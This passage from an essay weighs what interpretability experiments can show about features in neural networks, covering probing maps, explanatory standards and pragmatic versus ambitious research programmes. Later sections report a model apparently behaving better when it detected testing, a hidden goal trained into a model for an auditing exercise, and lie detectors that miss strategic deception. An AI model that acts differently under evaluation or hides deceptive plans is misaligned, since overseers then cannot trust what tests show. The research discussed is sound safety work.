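The reason is roughly that an unrestricted map can act as a codebook. Suppose four texts produce the activations 1.3, 2.8, 4.1 and 7.7. Since no two are the same, the map can assign each one whatever record the algorithm requires. It can also translate an altered record back into an activation that leads to the right name. For this, the network only has to give each text a different activation.

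Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. With a flexible map, language models with random weights passed the test with 100% accuracy on sentences like the one about Juana, though they could not do the task at all. A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible map succeeded almost perfectly from the start of training. The success of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

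As with interpretability scores, a test that random networks pass provides little evidence about what training does. If researchers can use only linear maps, the test can fail again, but interpreting a success then requires an assumption. If the network stores such records along directions, success is evidence that it stores this one, but the same experiment cannot also be the evidence that the network stores records that way. Sutter and colleagues admit that they find the linear results more convincing but cannot give a formal reason why. They also note that a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task itself.

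Testing a map on new material helps show whether it works like a codebook. Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on texts with one set of names, and it did badly on texts with different names, as one would expect of a codebook. People who disagree about how networks store information can accept this result.

This problem affects Gurnee and colleagues less, because they computed the lens directions once, from general texts, and used the same ones for every task, so the directions could not have been fitted to the answers of a particular test. In one experiment they tried each exchange on four different questions. Replacing "France" with "China", for example, should change the answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The intended answer became the most likely in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange. The exchanges worked best for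 countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues mention two possible explanations, and the failed exchanges are compatible with either. The model may handle small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens identifies, or it may represent them within that part in a form that does not match the directions for number words.

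## What standards have been proposed for claims about features

Mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain networks by their internal workings, has no agreed rule for what researchers can claim from an experiment like these exchanges. It lacks even a shared formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) points out. Researchers and philosophers have recently proposed several standards. Some require evidence that a person who doubts features exist could accept, but others assume at some point that features exist.

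### Explanations inside the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that a trained network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which researchers can extract. A network develops internal structure as it learns regularities in its data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the ideal account of its behaviour in terms of that structure the "ur-explanation", and argue that it is unique. The variables in this account are features, which are unseen and which researchers must posit and discover "like subatomic particles in physics".

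One proposed standard is faithfulness, the extent to which an explanation reproduces the network's activations at every layer as well as its output. For example, two programs might both sort a list correctly, one by swapping neighbours and the other by repeatedly picking out the smallest item. An account of one program would predict the other's output but not its intermediate steps.

A doubter can accept this test because it compares numbers with numbers, but it needs some restrictions. A copy of the network's weights would pass perfectly without explaining anything. An explanation in terms of features also needs a map from its steps to the activations, and Sutter and colleagues proved that almost any algorithm will fit if the map is unrestricted.

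Ayonrinde and Jaburi also set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic:

- It is model-level, meaning that it concerns the network and not the software around it.
- It is ontic, meaning that it refers to real entities.
- It is causal-mechanistic, meaning that it traces each step from cause to effect without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, meaning that it makes testable predictions.

The ontic condition reintroduces the circularity, because nobody can establish that an account of features refers to real entities without first establishing that features exist. A doubter can accept the condition as a statement of what researchers aim for, but cannot use it to decide whether they have succeeded.

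Their criteria for calling a pattern of activations a representation of some property are more useful. They adapt them from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding:

1. Information: a classifier could learn to predict the property from the activations.
2. Use: removing this information makes the network worse at tasks that depend on it.
3. Misrepresentation: copying the information in from another input makes the network predictably mistake the present input for one that has the property.

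One can check all three criteria without assuming that features exist. A claim about representation should also name a task, because an exchange can satisfy the third criterion for one task and not for another. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model named a French author but went on writing in Spanish. The criteria cannot show that a direction is a basic unit. A direction 20 degrees from the "right" one would probably also pass, since the cosine of the angle between them is 0.94.

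### Scoring an explanation on its virtues

Two explanations can meet all four conditions and still conflict. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, cite two teams whose accounts of the same model both appeared valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such accounts, they propose a list of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. These are the main ones:

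| Virtue | What it means |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The explanation makes the data it was built on probable |
| Co-explanation | It makes those data more probable together than one would expect from each separately |
| Fruitfulness | It makes new data probable |
| Simplicity | It posits few entities, or has a short description, or a short program can generate it |
| Hard-to-varyness | No small change would improve its accuracy by more than it adds in complexity |
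| Lawfulness | It appeals to general principles about networks |

They define most of these mathematically. Co-explanation, for example, is

log [ P(*x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*n*</sub> | *E*) / (P(*x*<sub>1</sub> | *E*) × … × P(*x*<sub>*n*</sub> | *E*)) ]

where *E* is the explanation and the *x*'s are the data. Perrin's evidence for atoms scores well on this. If Avogadro's number could lie anywhere within three powers of ten, the figures from resin grains and from droplets each have about a 1 in 15 chance of falling close to a given value. But if both accurately measure the same number, the chance that both fall there is also about 1 in 15, not 1 in 225, so the ratio in the formula is 15. If the two figures had nothing to do with each other, it would be 1.

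Ayonrinde and Jaburi give accounts based on sparse autoencoders some credit for co-explanation, because the same dictionary must be used for every activation in a layer. They are more critical of how easy these accounts are to vary. Some latents hardly affect the network's output, so their coefficients are effectively free parameters, and researchers often enlarge a dictionary without a clear reason.

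Whether this scoring presupposes features depends on the virtue being scored. Accuracy does not presuppose them, because anyone can calculate it from the error in the reconstructed activations. Simplicity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit is a slippery notion, is harder to score without presupposing features if it means counting entities. The days of the week might be one circular feature or seven separate ones, so the score depends on what counts as a feature, which is the question in dispute.

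They prefer to measure the length of a description in bits, which a doubter can accept, and this can change which dictionary is favoured. In the two-neuron network discussed earlier, the activations are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), equally often, and the sparsity penalty favoured a dictionary with a third, diagonal direction. But with either dictionary only three patterns of coefficients occur, so recording which one occurred takes log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.6 bits. The third direction saves nothing and takes extra bits to write down, so description length favours two directions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that using description length reduced unwanted feature splitting in real autoencoders and gave researchers a principled way to choose a dictionary's size.

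This is an improvement, but the shorter description may not be the right one. If a later layer responds only to red squares, it uses the diagonal direction, which the shortest description would leave out. The score is neutral, but it describes the activations and not what the network does with them. Méloux and colleagues add that explanatory virtues do not always single out one explanation, and that a claim to have found a network's true algorithm requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

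Compact proofs, the method Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate most highly, come closer to what a doubter would want. A researcher uses an explanation of a network to prove formally that the network's accuracy on some task is at least a certain figure. Running the network on every input would also prove this, but the proof would be enormously long. A good explanation allows a much shorter proof of nearly as high a figure, whereas one that misdescribes the network should give a weak proof. Someone who thinks features are a myth can still check the proof. Nobody yet knows how to get informative results this way for much larger models.

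### Lessons from neuroscience

Neuroscientists have been making inferences from the insides of neural systems for much longer than interpretability researchers have. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw five principles from that history and warn more generally that every inference depends on how the researcher took the measurements.

| Principle | What happened in neuroscience |
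|---|---|
| Treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis | Researchers could still read task information from groups of neurons in the prefrontal cortex after excluding the neurons that individually tracked it |
| Separate information that is present from information the system uses | Researchers could read an object's category from much of the human visual system, but only some of these signals predicted how people categorised it |
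| Separate having an effect from having a particular role | Briefly silencing a brain region in zebra finches disrupted their song at once, but destroying it disrupted their song only for a time |
| Separate the roles of parts from how the parts are organised | Activity in a mouse's motor cortex recovered after researchers silenced one hemisphere, but not after they silenced both |
| Look for what stays the same, then reconsider the unit | Neuroscientists moved from single neurons to populations, and then to how a population's activity changes over time |

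The principle about units addresses the circularity directly. A researcher who writes "the bridge feature fired" has already assumed that the unit is a feature. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to specify what they want to explain, and then to test whether single neurons, directions or larger groups explain it.

The finch experiments show how an intervention can mislead. Birds with permanent damage to the region recovered, but brief silencing alone would have suggested that they needed it to sing, because a sudden silence also upsets the regions that receive its signals. In networks, an intervention can instead make a component look less important than it was. When researchers remove an attention head, a component that moves information between positions in a text, later components may partly compensate for the loss. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore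 warns against giving such a component a meaningful label just because it matters to behaviour, carries readable information and has effects that researchers can reverse, since the label needs an intervention designed to test it.

The mouse experiment had such a design. Before a mouse moves, neurons in both hemispheres show activity that predicts the movement. The hemispheres might maintain this activity independently, back each other up, or depend on each other. Comparing the effects of silencing one hemisphere and silencing both supported a mixed account, in which either hemisphere can maintain the activity and can restore the other after a disturbance. All the evidence consists of recordings before and after a known change, and it favours this account because the others implied different results.

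Hu and colleagues' wording is not always neutral. They call information "represented" if someone can decode it, whereas Harding's criteria also require evidence that the network uses it. A doubter would agree only that the information is decodable. Hu and colleagues also don't say how much evidence is enough at each step. Their principles work better as a list of mistaken inferences than as a test for claims.

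One of their examples suggests that researchers might have better evidence for subspaces than for individual directions. When researchers train several autoencoders independently, individual latents may differ while the subspaces that groups of latents span stay much the same. However, autoencoders with the same design, trained on the same texts, could still share an error.

*Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in the field, proposes that an abstract should state whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions it needs, report a test of at least one of them, and explain what would change if the assumptions failed. This would turn many disputed claims into conditional ones that a doubter could accept.

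### One decomposition or many

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has a single correct list of parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level. A neuron's firing can be one step in a larger mechanism and also have its own mechanism, involving ion channels. Feature splitting may be a problem only for people who expect a unique list. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it helps researchers understand causes, make predictions and intervene.

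This removes one assumption that a doubter would reject, and predictions and interventions can supply neutral evidence. But it does not help with every conflict. Unlike descriptions of cells and organs, the two accounts of one model that Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention were incompatible, so at least one of them was wrong, even if it was useful.

Their distinction between vehicles and contents is probably more important for stating the evidence fairly. A vehicle is the internal thing that carries information, such as a direction, and its content is what it represents, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers use "feature" for both. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to single neurons, directions, dictionary elements and parts of circuits, all of which are vehicles. "The bridge feature" names a vehicle by its supposed content, so anyone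 who reports a measurement this way has already assigned the content. A doubter can agree that the direction exists, since any list of numbers defines one, and still ask why it represents the bridge rather than, say, texts written for tourists.

Williams and colleagues describe a case in which this kind of question improved the research. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a classifier on a language model's activations to predict whether statements were true, and titled their paper *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. A more neutral description of their result is that the activations contained information about whether the statements were true. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that such classifiers generalised poorly, and argued that a state is a belief only if it drives behaviour that fits its content. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built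 better datasets and used interventions to test whether the directions they found affected the model's output in the expected way.

### Features as useful summaries

One can also be an instrumentalist, setting aside whether features exist and treating unobserved entities as tools for prediction and control. On this view, a latent is a summary of activations, and it is a good one if it helps people do something they could not do as well without it. The instrumentalist's reasoning is not circular because it never concludes that the entity exists.

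Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda's team published in late 2025, comes close to this in practice. The team had hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely, but now recommends judging methods by "proxy tasks", measurable tasks that stand in for a goal nobody can yet test directly. It spent much of 2024 making sparse autoencoders rebuild activations more accurately, but found it hard to say what a slightly smaller error meant. The team learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built from a few latents to work better on unfamiliar inputs, but they mostly did not.

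Autoencoders have helped find things that nobody had thought to look for. In one exercise, researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to discover it. This is good evidence by any standard, because the right answer was known and anyone can check whether an investigator found it, even without believing in features.

Google DeepMind's leading example is harder for an instrumentalist to accommodate. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers derived a vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind says the researchers needed only a very incomplete understanding of the model.

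But the 8% is useful only if it indicates how the model would behave when it doesn't think it is being tested. If the vector merely made the model behave worse, the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. Google DeepMind recognises that such side effects are hard to rule out. So even this practical success depends on a claim about causes inside the network. The post sets out a research strategy, not a theory of what exists, and it freely describes models as having representations.

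Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people need to know the real mechanism when competing hypotheses predict the same behaviour. For example, a scheming model, which pretends to share its developers' aims, may behave exactly like one that does share them. Gao also argues that a fix that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning in a future model.

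A doubter could accept Gao's own standard, which is to replace a model's activations with ones calculated from the researchers' explanations and see whether the model still performs as well. He concedes that every existing method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. It seems that the pragmatic researchers have a standard they can sometimes meet but that doesn't establish mechanisms, while the ambitious ones have a more demanding standard that nobody has met.

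### Claims that something is absent

Instrumentalism limits negative claims the most. Suppose a company wants to say its model has no representation of a plan to deceive people. If features are only summaries, the absence of a "deception" latent doesn't rule out such a plan, because the summary may have left it out.

A detector that does well on a proxy task doesn't close this gap. Google DeepMind warns that a lie detector might catch only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now, and so do very well on a benchmark while missing strategic deception. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous representation, and a detector with no false alarms finds nothing. If the detector catches 95% of such representations, the chance falls to about 0.6%, but if it catches only 30%, the chance is still about 7%. The calculation depends on how well the detector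 catches whatever form the representation takes in this model, while the benchmark measures only its success on known examples.

Even if features exist, a claim that a network lacks a dangerous property needs a reason to think that the search was complete. Under Smith's weak hypothesis, networks represent some features as directions, but a dangerous property could take another form. A commenter on Gao's post similarly objected that a perfectly reliable answer about a network requires showing that no hidden structure in it would overturn the answer. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as seeing no realistic prospect of the "robust guarantees" that some people want from interpretability.

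A company could perhaps avoid the question of representations by proving that its model never produces a certain kind of output, whatever the input. A doubter could accept such a proof, but nobody knows how to construct one for large models.
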